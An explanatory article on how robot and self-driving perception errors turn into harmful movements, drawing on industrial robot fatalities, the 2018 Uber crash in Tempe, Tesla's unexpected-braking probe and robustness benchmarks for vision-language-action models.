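# Robots That Sense and Act: How Perception Affects Safety and Reliability

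## What does a robot sense, and how does that become movement?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a body, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a car. Sensors produce raw readings, software uses them to estimate what is nearby, and motors act on that estimate. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety research in the field, reserves the term for systems that continuously link learned perception to action and to feedback from their surroundings. This excludes the many robots that only repeat a programme, as early robots did even when a person stood in the way.

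Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, died in January 1979 inside a machine of that older sort. It was a five-storey storage system in which one-ton carts with mechanical arms put castings on shelves and took them off. According to The Michigan Daily's *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), an Associated Press report on the trial, the system had apparently been giving wrong counts of the parts on its shelves, so someone asked Williams to climb up and fetch parts himself. A cart's arm hit him in the head. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), the Michigan Court of Appeals wrote that the cart came from behind and crushed him.

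A jury awarded his family $10 million against the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, which later settled for less, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989). The family had argued that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. Litton blamed Ford for letting an untrained man in while the lockout, a system for shutting the machine down when people are inside, was off. HowStuffWorks adds that the robot had no technology to change its behaviour when a person was present. The court opinions do not describe the carts' sensors, but both sides' accounts are consistent with a machine that was safe only if someone switched it off first.

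### From fences to sensors

For decades, the industry protected workers mainly by keeping them away from robots. In *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, recommended putting a barrier around the robot and fitting the gate with an electrical interlock that stops the robot when the gate opens. As a backup, it recommended motion sensors, floor sensors or light curtains, which are rows of light beams across an opening. Another death prompted this advice. In July 1984, the operator of a die-casting line got past a safety rail, apparently to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the back end of a robot pinned him against a steel pole. The entrance in the rail had an interlock, but he had gone over, through or around the rail instead, and no other device that could detect a person was working.

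An interlocked fence senses only whether its gate is open. This is a fair substitute for sensing people as long as they use the gate, but it works poorly for anyone whose job is inside the fence. Williams went in to fetch parts. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts how Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker, hopped over a fence in 1981 to fix a robot arm that then crushed him. A contractor who died at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015 was installing the robot that killed him. *A Robot May Not Injure a Worker* (Murashov, Hearl and Howard, 2015) cited the Volkswagen case and described most industrial robots as "unaware of their surroundings". It said that isolation was no longer an option for collaborative robots, which work alongside people by design, and that proximity sensors and other controls would have to take over. NIOSH has since called barriers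 "no longer valid" for collaborative and mobile robots, according to the American Industrial Hygiene Association's *NIOSH Proposes Study to Improve Safety of Human-Robot Interaction*.

There is also a commercial reason for robots to detect people. Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoids, had to keep its earlier Digit robots behind barriers, and its chief business officer complained that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls. In September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, designed to work without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes new sensors and AI algorithms that detect people nearby so that the robot can stop or sit down. The robot also gives visible and audible signals before it moves. Agility has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, but presumably almost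 all of them with earlier models, so the figure is weak evidence of how well Digit 5 detects people.

In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interview about Agility's robots, the speaker says a humanoid coming down an aisle must first recognise that the thing ahead is a human, "not a stone pillar", and then power down parts of itself. Where there is no fence, powering down depends on recognising the human.

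### What the sensors measure

| Sensor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Camera | Brightness and colour at each pixel; distance only by inference |
| Depth camera | Distance at each pixel, from a projected pattern, the travel time of light, or two lenses side by side |
| Lidar | Distance to many points, from the return time of laser pulses |
| Radar | Distance and speed of approach, from reflected radio waves |
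| Microphone | Sound, such as an instruction or a shout |
| Force sensor | Push and twist at one place, usually a wrist or a joint |
| Tactile skin | Where something touches the robot's surface, and how hard |
| Proprioception | The robot's own joint positions, speeds and forces |

Cameras, lidar, radar and microphones work at a distance, so they can detect a person before the robot reaches them. Force sensors and most tactile skins respond only on contact, which may be early enough to prevent an injury from a slow, light arm but is far too late for a car. Automated cars rely on cameras, lidar and radar, together with satellite positioning and motion sensors. Each type of sensor fails in some conditions, which is one reason to use several.

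Perception turns sensor readings into something a controller can act on, such as "person, 3 metres ahead". The sensors themselves don't identify what they detect. A laser pulse that bounces off someone three metres away comes back after 20 billionths of a second, and the lidar outputs only a distance in a certain direction. Trained neural networks now do much of the perception, and they typically output a label with a score.

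Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system treats a detection as real. Suppose a detector gives a half-hidden hand a score of 0.4. If the threshold is 0.5, the system misses the hand. Lowering it to 0.3 lets the system register the hand, but the system may also mistake a pair of gloves on the bench for a hand and stop, which is a false alarm. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better detector or better readings.

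### The modular pipeline

Suppose a robot arm is moving to pick up a cup from a table when someone's hand enters the scene. In a modular pipeline, separate programs handle detection, tracking, planning and control, and each passes its result to the next. Feng and colleagues trace this long-standing approach to designs such as 4D/RCS, a model from the US standards institute NIST that split the control of an unmanned vehicle into sensing, world modelling, value judgement and behaviour generation.

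The first step is detection, in which a network trained on labelled pictures draws a box around the cup and the depth camera supplies the distance. When the hand appears, the detector should output a second box with the label "hand". Tracking then links the boxes from frame to frame, so that the hand in one picture and the hand in the next are treated as one object with a position and a speed. Trackers often wait for several detections in a row before they confirm an object, because a single box may be a momentary error. Planning uses the confirmed objects to compute a path to the cup that keeps a set distance from the hand, or a stop if there is no such path. Control converts the path into motor commands, often hundreds of times a second, and uses proprioception to check that the joints are following it.

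Each stage leaves a record of what it passed to the next, which an engineer can use to trace a fault. Suppose the gripper hits the hand. If the log contains no box for the hand, the detector missed it. If there is a box but no confirmed track, the tracker discarded it. If there is a track but the planned path runs through it, the planner is at fault, perhaps because its margin was too small. If the path stopped short of the hand but the arm kept moving, the engineer should check the controller or the brakes. The engineer can then test each stage separately, using the same recorded images as input.

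The drawback is that the planner receives only a list of objects from the earlier stages, not the picture itself. Even a planner with no bugs can send the gripper through a person's hand if the hand isn't on the list. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), another survey of the field, describes how perception errors grow through the later stages, with a misclassified object leading to flawed reasoning, then to an unsafe plan and a dangerous action.

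### The end-to-end policy

A policy is the function that maps what a robot senses to its next action. In an end-to-end design, one trained network turns images into movement. The type that now gets the most attention in robotics is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. It takes camera images, a written instruction such as "pick up the cup", and usually the robot's joint positions.

A typical VLA cuts each image into small patches and converts each patch and each piece of the instruction into a list of numbers. Successive layers combine these lists, so the word "cup" can change how much the patches showing the cup contribute to the result. The final part of the network outputs a movement as a few numbers for how far to shift and turn the gripper and one for opening or closing it. Many VLAs output a short run of movements at once, called a chunk, and the robot carries out some or all of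 it before the network processes a new image.

Engineers train these networks largely on demonstrations. A person steers the robot through the task while a computer records the images and movements, and training adjusts the network until its movements resemble the person's. This procedure doesn't require the network to learn what a hand is, let alone to avoid one. The network may well pause when a colleague reaches across the table if the demonstrators did the same. But if nobody reached across the table during the demonstrations, the hand is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and those in use, and the training data don't determine how the robot will respond. The arm might slow down, continue to the cup as if the table were clear, or close its gripper on the hand.

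Errors are harder to trace afterwards in the network than in the pipeline. The log holds the images, the instruction and the movements, with only millions of unlabelled intermediate numbers between them. The network would output "forward three centimetres" whether it had failed to detect the hand or had detected it without this affecting the movement. The first fault calls for more pictures of hands in training, and the second for different training on how to respond to them. Engineers can partly address this problem by training a small classifier, or probe, to test whether the network's internal numbers indicate that a hand is present, or by having the network output a box or a sentence before the robot moves. But a successful probe proves only that the information was there, not that the movement depended on it.

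End-to-end designs give up the readable handovers because a list of boxes leaves out information. A person leaning forward to reach for a cup is visible in the image well before their hand is near it, and an end-to-end network can learn to use that cue without anyone labeling it. One VLA can also take on many tasks when given differently worded instructions, whereas a pipeline may need new code. In practice, the two designs are combined. A VLA often supplies the target positions while a conventional controller moves the joints, and certified safety functions can run entirely outside the learned system.

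Whichever design it uses, the robot works in a closed loop, where each action changes what it senses next. This often helps the robot correct errors. If the gripper is a centimetre too far left, the next image shows the gap and the next movement can close it. But an action can also make sensing harder. An arm reaching for the cup, for example, may block the camera's view of the hand. Feng and colleagues regard the loop as the main practical difference between embodied AI and other AI, because physical dynamics can amplify a failure before anything corrects it.

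### Reliability and safety

It is easy to confuse a robot's reliability (whether it gets its task done) with its safety (whether anyone comes to harm), because a robot that works well looks safe.

The die-casting robot of 1984 shows how much safety and reliability can differ. Its job was to move parts from one machine to another, and it killed a man while operating, though NIOSH described no malfunction in it. By contrast, an arm that stops for every shadow injures nobody but never delivers the cup. An ordinary success rate doesn't show whether a robot is safe. If a robot picks up the cup on 95 of 100 attempts, the gripper may simply have closed on air in the five failures, while the arm may have knocked someone's wrist during one of the successes.

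Missed detections mostly reduce safety, and false alarms mostly reduce reliability, but a false alarm can also be dangerous. A car that brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there may get hit from behind, and a legged humanoid that stops by just cutting its power can fall on someone. Claims Journal notes that humanoids with legs are less predictable near people than similar machines on wheels, and pose a bigger risk.

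Feng and colleagues use a much wider definition of safety, under which a system should stay controllable, interpretable, recoverable and aligned with human intent despite faults, attacks and unusual surroundings. These properties are desirable and should prevent injuries. But one of the measures they propose for alignment is the rate of completed tasks under constraints meant to protect people, which mixes reliability into safety. Keeping the two separate makes it possible to ask how much a gain in one reduces the other.

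### What a physical error adds

Feng and colleagues point out that the same perception model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. If the model fails to detect a hand, a photo app files a picture in the wrong album, but a robot arm may break someone's finger.

Part of the difference is that a person has time to check a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, while a robot keeps moving as its software processes what it senses. The distance it needs to stop is roughly *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before braking starts and *a* the deceleration. Suppose the gripper travels at half a metre per second and can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared. If the tracker needs three frames from a camera that takes 30 a second, the delay is a tenth of a second, and the gripper covers five centimetres before it starts to brake and another five while braking.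 If instead a VLA has to finish a half-second chunk before it processes the image with the hand in it, the gripper travels 30 centimetres in total, which may be enough to hit the hand.

Because of momentum, a robot needs more distance to stop when it is moving faster. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, with a delay of half a second and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, stops in about 21 metres. At 100 kilometres per hour it needs about 69 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If its detector reliably finds pedestrians only up to 40 metres away, the car can therefore stop in time at the lower speed but not at the higher one. A heavier machine also hits with more energy at the same speed if it fails to stop. A one-ton cart rolling at walking pace carries about as much energy as a 90-kilogram man who has fallen one metre.

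Finally, most physical actions cannot be undone. Feng and colleagues therefore treat recovery as a separate requirement, since making failures rarer does not determine what a robot should do once one has begun. At Urada's plant in 1981, opening the fence would have stopped the robot by cutting its power. According to Posch, Urada's colleagues were unfamiliar with the controls and did not know this, and the robot had already crushed him by the time someone shut it down.

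## How does a perception error turn into a harmful movement?

A wrong sensor reading becomes dangerous only when the machine moves because of it or keeps moving when it should have stopped. Often the reading is wrong only briefly, but the correct one arrives too late.

### Lost time

A car travelling at 18 metres per second (about 65 kilometres per hour) and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 18²/(2 × 6) = 27 metres to stop. Each second of delay before the brakes come on adds 18 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 45 metres ahead, the car has one second for detection, tracking, planning and brake lag.

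Beyond that limit, even a short extra delay sharply increases the impact speed. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the car has 18 metres left to brake and hits the pedestrian at about 10 metres per second. With 2 seconds, it has 9 metres left and hits at almost 15, and with 2.5 seconds it doesn't brake at all before the impact. A braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres, so the first half-second over the limit adds more to the impact speed than the next two half-seconds together. A detector that eventually finds every pedestrian can still be unsafe if it finds them too late, and scoring it on single images won't reveal this.

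Safety standards use a version of this arithmetic to set how far a robot arm must stay from a person. Policies that output movements in chunks have part of the delay built in. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading systems run for as long as half a second to a second before they process a new image. Designers have accepted such long chunks partly because the chunks seemed to help with errors that build on each other.

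### Compounding errors

When a policy is trained to imitate a skilled person's demonstrations, the recordings contain few awkward gripper positions and few examples of how to get out of them. If glare makes a cup appear a centimetre to the left of its true position, the gripper leaves the demonstrated path. The next image then differs slightly from the training images, and the next movement is a little worse. As these errors build up, the policy's own movements cause a distribution shift by taking the robot into states that the training never covered.

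In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed how much a policy's errors can add up over a task of *T* steps. Each step has a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for a step spent pushing against something the robot shouldn't touch. If ε is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits, then plain imitation can add up to ε*T*² to the expert's total penalty. A policy that differs from the expert once in a thousand choices in those states (ε = 0.001) can therefore add a penalty of up to 10 over 100 steps, equivalent to ten steps with the maximum penalty.

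The square in the bound comes from the worst case. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean a 10% chance of an error at the first step and no chance of one later. If the robot cannot recover from that first error, all 100 steps go badly, so the expected number of bad steps is 10. If the chance of error is spread evenly over the task, the same reasoning gives about 5. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems reach the bound. It is still a maximum rather than a forecast, since in many tasks the robot can recover from an error such as bumping a cup.

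Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), has the learned policy run the task while an expert supplies the right action for each state the policy reaches. Engineers add these corrections to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat. The bound becomes *u*ε*T*, where ε now measures errors in the states that the policy reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With *u* = 1 and the same numbers as before, the extra cost is at most 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure.

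The comparison makes interactive correction look somewhat better than it is. The two bounds use the same symbol for different error rates, and a policy that errs once in a thousand choices in states the expert visits may well err more often in the states it reaches on its own. More importantly for safety, *u* stays small only if the expert could recover from an error within a few steps. An expert could do so if a gripper were a centimetre off, but not if the arm had just knocked a pan of hot oil off the stove. For irreversible errors like this, which include many of those that injure people, *u* can be as large as *T*, which brings the bound back to 10.

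Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no physical damage. On a real robot, someone has to watch an imperfect policy and be ready to intervene when it makes mistakes. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) describes this repeated monitoring and intervention as costly to scale. It proposes having AI agents write small programs to correct the specific weaknesses a VLA shows when it runs.

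These bounds are also hard to apply to robots because they assume that the policy can usually match the expert's action exactly. That is realistic for a game controller with a few buttons, but a robot arm moves by continuous amounts, and its policy might command a movement of 12.3 millimetres where the expert would choose 12.4. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system that damps out disturbances if left alone. For example, a deviation of 0.1 millimetres that grows by 10% at each step reaches 1.4 metres after 100 steps. In their simulation of a case constructed to be hard, all the learned policies eventually strayed further than a controller that sent no commands.

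The proof covers simple policies, which respond smoothly to what they sense and respond the same way each time, apart from any random noise that doesn't depend on the state. Simchowitz and colleagues found that executing actions in chunks can avoid the problem, as can diffusion policies, which generate each movement by gradually refining random noise. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states also work, and they can help even with inherently unstable machines, such as a standing humanoid, for which no choice of algorithm is enough in the worst case. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites the result as a reason to study chunks and more exploratory demonstrations.

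How much this matters in practice is less clear. Zeng and colleagues trained policies on four simulated tasks, with at least 200 demonstrations, and varied how long each policy moved before processing a new image. When the demonstrators relied on memory, as people do, moving longer between images helped. When automated demonstrators acted only on the current scene, the policies generally did best if they processed a new image after every movement. On a furniture assembly task, DAgger-style correction changed the results much less than changing the demonstrator did. The researchers think moving longer between images mostly makes up for short memory, since many policies receive only the last one or two images. Policies with enough memory did best when they processed a new image after every movement.

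If this result holds up, it is good for safety, because it suggests that robots may not need to move for half a second without using new sensor data. But Zeng and colleagues measured task success in fairly calm scenes, with plenty of training data. They did not test what happens when a person reaches into the robot's path, and they still found that compounding errors matter.

### The crash in Tempe

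Perception errors can also cause harm in a conventional pipeline without any single stage failing completely. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

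According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was a modified Volvo with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its driving system reported no sensor faults. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away and travelling at 44 miles per hour. Moderate braking, at 6 metres per second squared, could have stopped it in about 33 metres. The driving system then repeatedly changed how it labelled her.

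| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
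| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. That error alone didn't have to be fatal, since the car was also supposed to avoid vehicles and bicycles. Worse, each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without those positions it couldn't compute which way she was moving, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. Comparing her positions a second apart, regardless of the labels, would have shown that she was walking towards the car's lane.

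When a label lasted long enough for the software to use her movement again, the label made the prediction wrong. The software assigned vehicles and bicycles the goal of travelling along their lane. It had no such goal for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although it could have predicted a crossing from a person's speed if it had continuously labelled them a pedestrian. Uber had reason to expect people to cross there because its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and it trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers.

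At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path and that plan no longer worked. Avoiding her now required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or building up the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed, which the system classed as an emergency. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the human operator had a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator when this pause began. Uber told investigators that it had added the pause because a false alarm might cause an extreme manoeuvre.

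The pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The car still couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits, and its designers had ruled out braking hard just to make a collision less severe, so the car sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

Removing only the one-second pause would probably have changed little. When the pause began, the car had about 22 metres left. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from that instant, it would have hit her at around 17 miles per hour. But because the system limited how fast braking could build up, reaching that rate would have taken 1.4 seconds, and the car would still have hit her at roughly 35 miles per hour. Before the pause began, the system had already lost more than four seconds to unstable labels, during which ordinary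 braking would have been enough.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes and to account for people crossing anywhere. It also removed the pause, let the car brake to make a crash less severe, and quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking force can increase. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking within half a second and avoided her. This was the company's own simulation of a crash its engineers had already studied, so it is only weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar case.

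Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have saved her. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The system began braking only 1.4 seconds before impact, but this often slowed the car enough for her to walk clear.

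The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The software faults still mattered. Uber relied on the operator because it expected the software to make errors, but it gave her no warning when the software detected an emergency.

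### Misses and false alarms

Uber had good reason to worry about false alarms, though its solution was unreasonable. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If a detector reports an obstacle that isn't there in one frame out of 10,000, the car gets about 11 false alarms an hour. Braking hard for each one would make the car unusable and could cause rear-end crashes. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB did not say how many, if any, followed needless braking.

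This is why trackers wait for several detections in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, requiring two in a row would reduce the false alarms to about one every 900 hours, and requiring three would nearly eliminate them. But errors are rarely independent. A shadow that looks like an obstacle in one frame will probably still look like one a thirtieth of a second later. Waiting therefore filters out brief errors much better than persistent ones.

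Requiring three detections in a row also delays the car's response. A car at 18 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in three frames, which is tolerable, but the delay is longer for people who are hard to see. If the detector finds a clearly visible pedestrian in 90% of frames, it takes fewer than four frames on average to get three detections in a row. If it finds a half-hidden pedestrian in only 50% of frames, it takes 14 frames on average, and the car covers more than 8 metres before the system confirms the detection. These averages again treat the frames as independent, but in reality the detector may miss a person for as long as they stay behind the same parked van. Accepting any three detections out of five frames would shorten the delay but let through more false alarms.

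A US investigation of Tesla illustrates the opposite error. In February 2022, NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened a probe into cars that braked for no apparent reason while driver assistance was on. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) lists 354 complaints in nine months. Drivers reported that the cars braked without warning at highway speeds, often several times in one drive.

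NHTSA's probe into unexpected braking in Teslas covered 695,000 cars by the time it closed, and the agency had received 1,182 complaints. Including reports held by Tesla and removing duplicates brought the total to about 25,900. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the closing document, describes a typical loss of 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds. Many drivers reported sunny conditions with shadows on the road. Some of Tesla's data also coincided with its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The regulator found no collisions. It cited a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers" and announced the closure on 2 July 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

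This outcome is physically plausible because a car that loses 15 miles per hour over two seconds ends up about 7 metres behind where it would have been, and most following drivers leave more room than that. The Tesla drivers also typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel would have had no driver to do this, and a car with a lorry close behind it would have had less room to slow down safely.

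Tesla released software updates in early 2022 to reduce the unexpected braking, and complaints fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. Complaints are a rough measure because, as NHTSA noted, they also rose and fell with news coverage. More importantly, the document closing the probe doesn't report whether the updates made the cars slower to respond to real obstacles, which could offset the benefit of fewer false alarms. NHTSA stressed that closing the probe was not a finding that no defect exists, and it has separately investigated how Tesla's system performs in poor visibility.

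### How uncertainty gets lost

A car that can only brake hard or do nothing faces a harsher trade-off than necessary between missing people and reacting to false alarms. If hitting someone is a thousand times worse than slowing down for nothing, the car should slow whenever the chance that someone is there exceeds about one in a thousand. Emergency stops on such slight evidence would be impractical, but the car could slow gently. If it is travelling at 18 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared for two seconds, it slows to 14 metres per second, and the distance it needs for a firm stop falls from 27 metres to about 16. If the alarm was false, the passengers have lost less than a second once the car is back up to speed.

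To allow for uncertainty in what a robot perceives, the planner needs to receive that uncertainty along with the label. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of failures in embodied AI, reports that perception, planning and control modules rarely pass uncertainty to each other explicitly. As a result, robots often act aggressively when they should slow down, look again or wait. For example, a detector might score an object 0.40 for vehicle, 0.35 for bicycle and 0.25 for pedestrian. If the planner receives only the word "vehicle", it cannot account for the one-in-four chance that the object is a pedestrian.

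In Tempe, the repeated label changes were a sign that something was wrong. A simple rule could have slowed the car for any nearby object whose label kept changing. The car did slow slightly before the emergency began, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

End-to-end policies don't pass labels between modules, but they can also lose uncertainty. Some systems smooth the robot's motion by averaging successive predictions, and Zeng and colleagues warn that this can merge distinct options into their mean. If a policy has learned to pass an obstacle on either the left or the right, the average of "go left" and "go right" is straight ahead into the obstacle, even though both original predictions were safe.

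But passing confidence scores to the planner helps only if they are roughly accurate. A neural network can give a wrong label a score of 0.95, and a planner that relies on that score will plan no more cautiously than one that received only the label.

### Why equal accuracy can carry unequal risk

Two detectors that each find pedestrians in 99% of frames can pose different risks. One might miss each person in 1% of frames at random, for about a thirtieth of a second at a time. A car using it will almost always brake in time. The other might detect 99 people out of 100 in every frame but never detect the hundredth, perhaps because that person is in a wheelchair or carrying a large box. A car using that detector may drive into one in every hundred people who cross its path.

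The physical situation matters as much as the pattern of errors. Ma and colleagues point out that the same action can have very different consequences in different physical states. During a half-second miss, a delivery robot moving at 1 metre per second travels half a metre, while a car moving at 18 metres per second travels nine metres. The car's miss may not matter if the pedestrian is 100 metres away, but at 30 metres the car can no longer stop in time. An average over all the images in a test set gives these misses equal weight.

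It also counts all labelling errors equally, although their effects depend on how the planner uses the labels. A car that stops for any large object in its lane will still stop if it mistakes a parked van for a skip. When Uber's software labelled a pedestrian as a bicycle, it treated them as a rider who would stay in their lane instead of a person who might cross the road.

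## What happens when the camera, the light or the scene changes?

The demonstrations used to train a VLA usually show a task from one camera position, in similar light and with the objects in roughly the same places. Once the robot is at work, someone may knock the camera, sunlight may come through the window or a colleague may leave a mug on the bench. People hardly notice these changes, but each is a distribution shift for the policy. Researchers measure the effect mostly in simulators, where they can change one thing, keep the task the same and count how often the robot still completes it.

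Most of these tests build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows instructions to move household objects, such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. It has four suites of ten tasks each. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the success rate of the best open models at 93% to 98%, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

### Seven kinds of change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on LIBERO after changing the conditions in seven ways in *LIBERO-Plus*. They moved the fixed camera facing the table, started the arm in a different pose, reworded the instruction, changed the lighting, put new textures on the table and walls, blurred or fogged the images, and rearranged the objects or added new ones. The results table shows success rates in percent for six of the models and five of the changes. OpenVLA-OFT is a faster version of the open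 model OpenVLA, and π0 comes from the company Physical Intelligence.

| Model | No change | Camera | Starting pose | Light | Background | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 70.3 |
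| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 34.3 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 31.6 |

The average success rate across all ten models fell by 62 percentage points when the camera moved and by 60 when the arm started in a different pose. Image noise lowered it by 40 points. New lighting, rearranged objects, new wording and new backgrounds each lowered it by between 23 and 30 points.

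This order makes sense geometrically. A new tablecloth changes the colours in the image but not where the cup appears in it. Moving the camera shifts the cup to another part of the image, and a policy that has learned to associate that part with a particular reach will send the gripper to the wrong place.

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest are large. Their camera tests include swinging the camera around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees and moving it up to twice as far away, which is more like remounting it than bumping it. Cui and colleagues graded changes to the robot's hardware in five steps. Average success was 93.2% without changes, 91.4% at the smallest step (such as twisting the camera by 2 degrees), 76.7% at the middle step and 50.9% at the largest. Moving the fixed camera lowered success the most, roughly halving it at the middle step. Cui and colleagues also checked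 that every changed task was still solvable.

A camera on the robot's wrist helps a lot when the fixed camera moves. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% to 59.7% with a wrist camera and from 95.3% to 16.8% without one. The wrist camera travels with the gripper, so it shows the cup from a familiar angle wherever the other camera stands. But LIBERO-Plus never disturbs the wrist camera's position, so its camera score partly measures how well a policy performs with the unchanged view. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) treats this as a confound and blanks out the wrist images in both training and testing. On an installed robot, the wrist camera helps as long as its own bracket stays in place. When Cui and colleagues twisted and shifted that bracket, π0.5, the successor to π0, fell from 96.9% to an average of 67.4%.

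### What the policies had learned

Some of the smaller losses have more than one possible explanation, so they may be less reassuring than they look. Fei and colleagues ran four more experiments to tell the explanations apart.

The policies relied on their cameras rather than replaying a memorised movement, since success dropped to almost zero when the researchers replaced all the images with black frames. When they blacked out only the fixed camera, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. Fei and colleagues therefore credit the wrist view for the small losses under new lighting, but this is only part of the explanation. OpenVLA, NORA and WorldVLA, which have no wrist camera, lost 50 to 72 points in new light, while the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera lost only 27.

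Five of the models also succeeded almost as often when unfamiliar objects appeared on the table, but success fell sharply when the researchers moved the target. The policies had apparently learned to find the target by its usual position rather than its appearance. A cue like this, which works throughout training but isn't what the task depends on, is called a learned shortcut. The experiment doesn't quite prove that the policies used one, because reaching a new place also takes a movement that they have practised less.

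*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) provides better evidence by putting a different object in the target's usual place. π0.5 still succeeded in 93% of attempts when an extra object of the target's colour was elsewhere on the table. When the object was in the target's usual place, π0.5 succeeded in 22%, and none of the other five models did better. The gripper often touched only the wrong object. Covering up the target in the camera images hardly mattered, and π0.5 still succeeded in 93% of those attempts. An arm that goes to the usual place and closes on whatever is there is worrying to work beside, because it might close on a person's hand.

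In the third experiment, rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by only 16 points. This could mean that the model had learned to interpret language well or that the instruction hardly affected its movements. When Fei and colleagues gave it a blank instruction, its success rate barely changed on the Object suite and dropped clearly only on the suite of long tasks. Coping with new wording on the Object suite is therefore not evidence that the model understands the instruction, because it could infer the task from the scene.

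All tasks in the Goal suite share the same objects and layout, so the scene alone doesn't identify the task. Rewording the instructions cut OpenVLA-OFT's success to 53% on this suite, compared with 99% on the Object suite. The wording therefore does seem to matter when the scene doesn't identify the task, but that is hard to reconcile with another result on the Goal suite, where a blank instruction had no clear effect.

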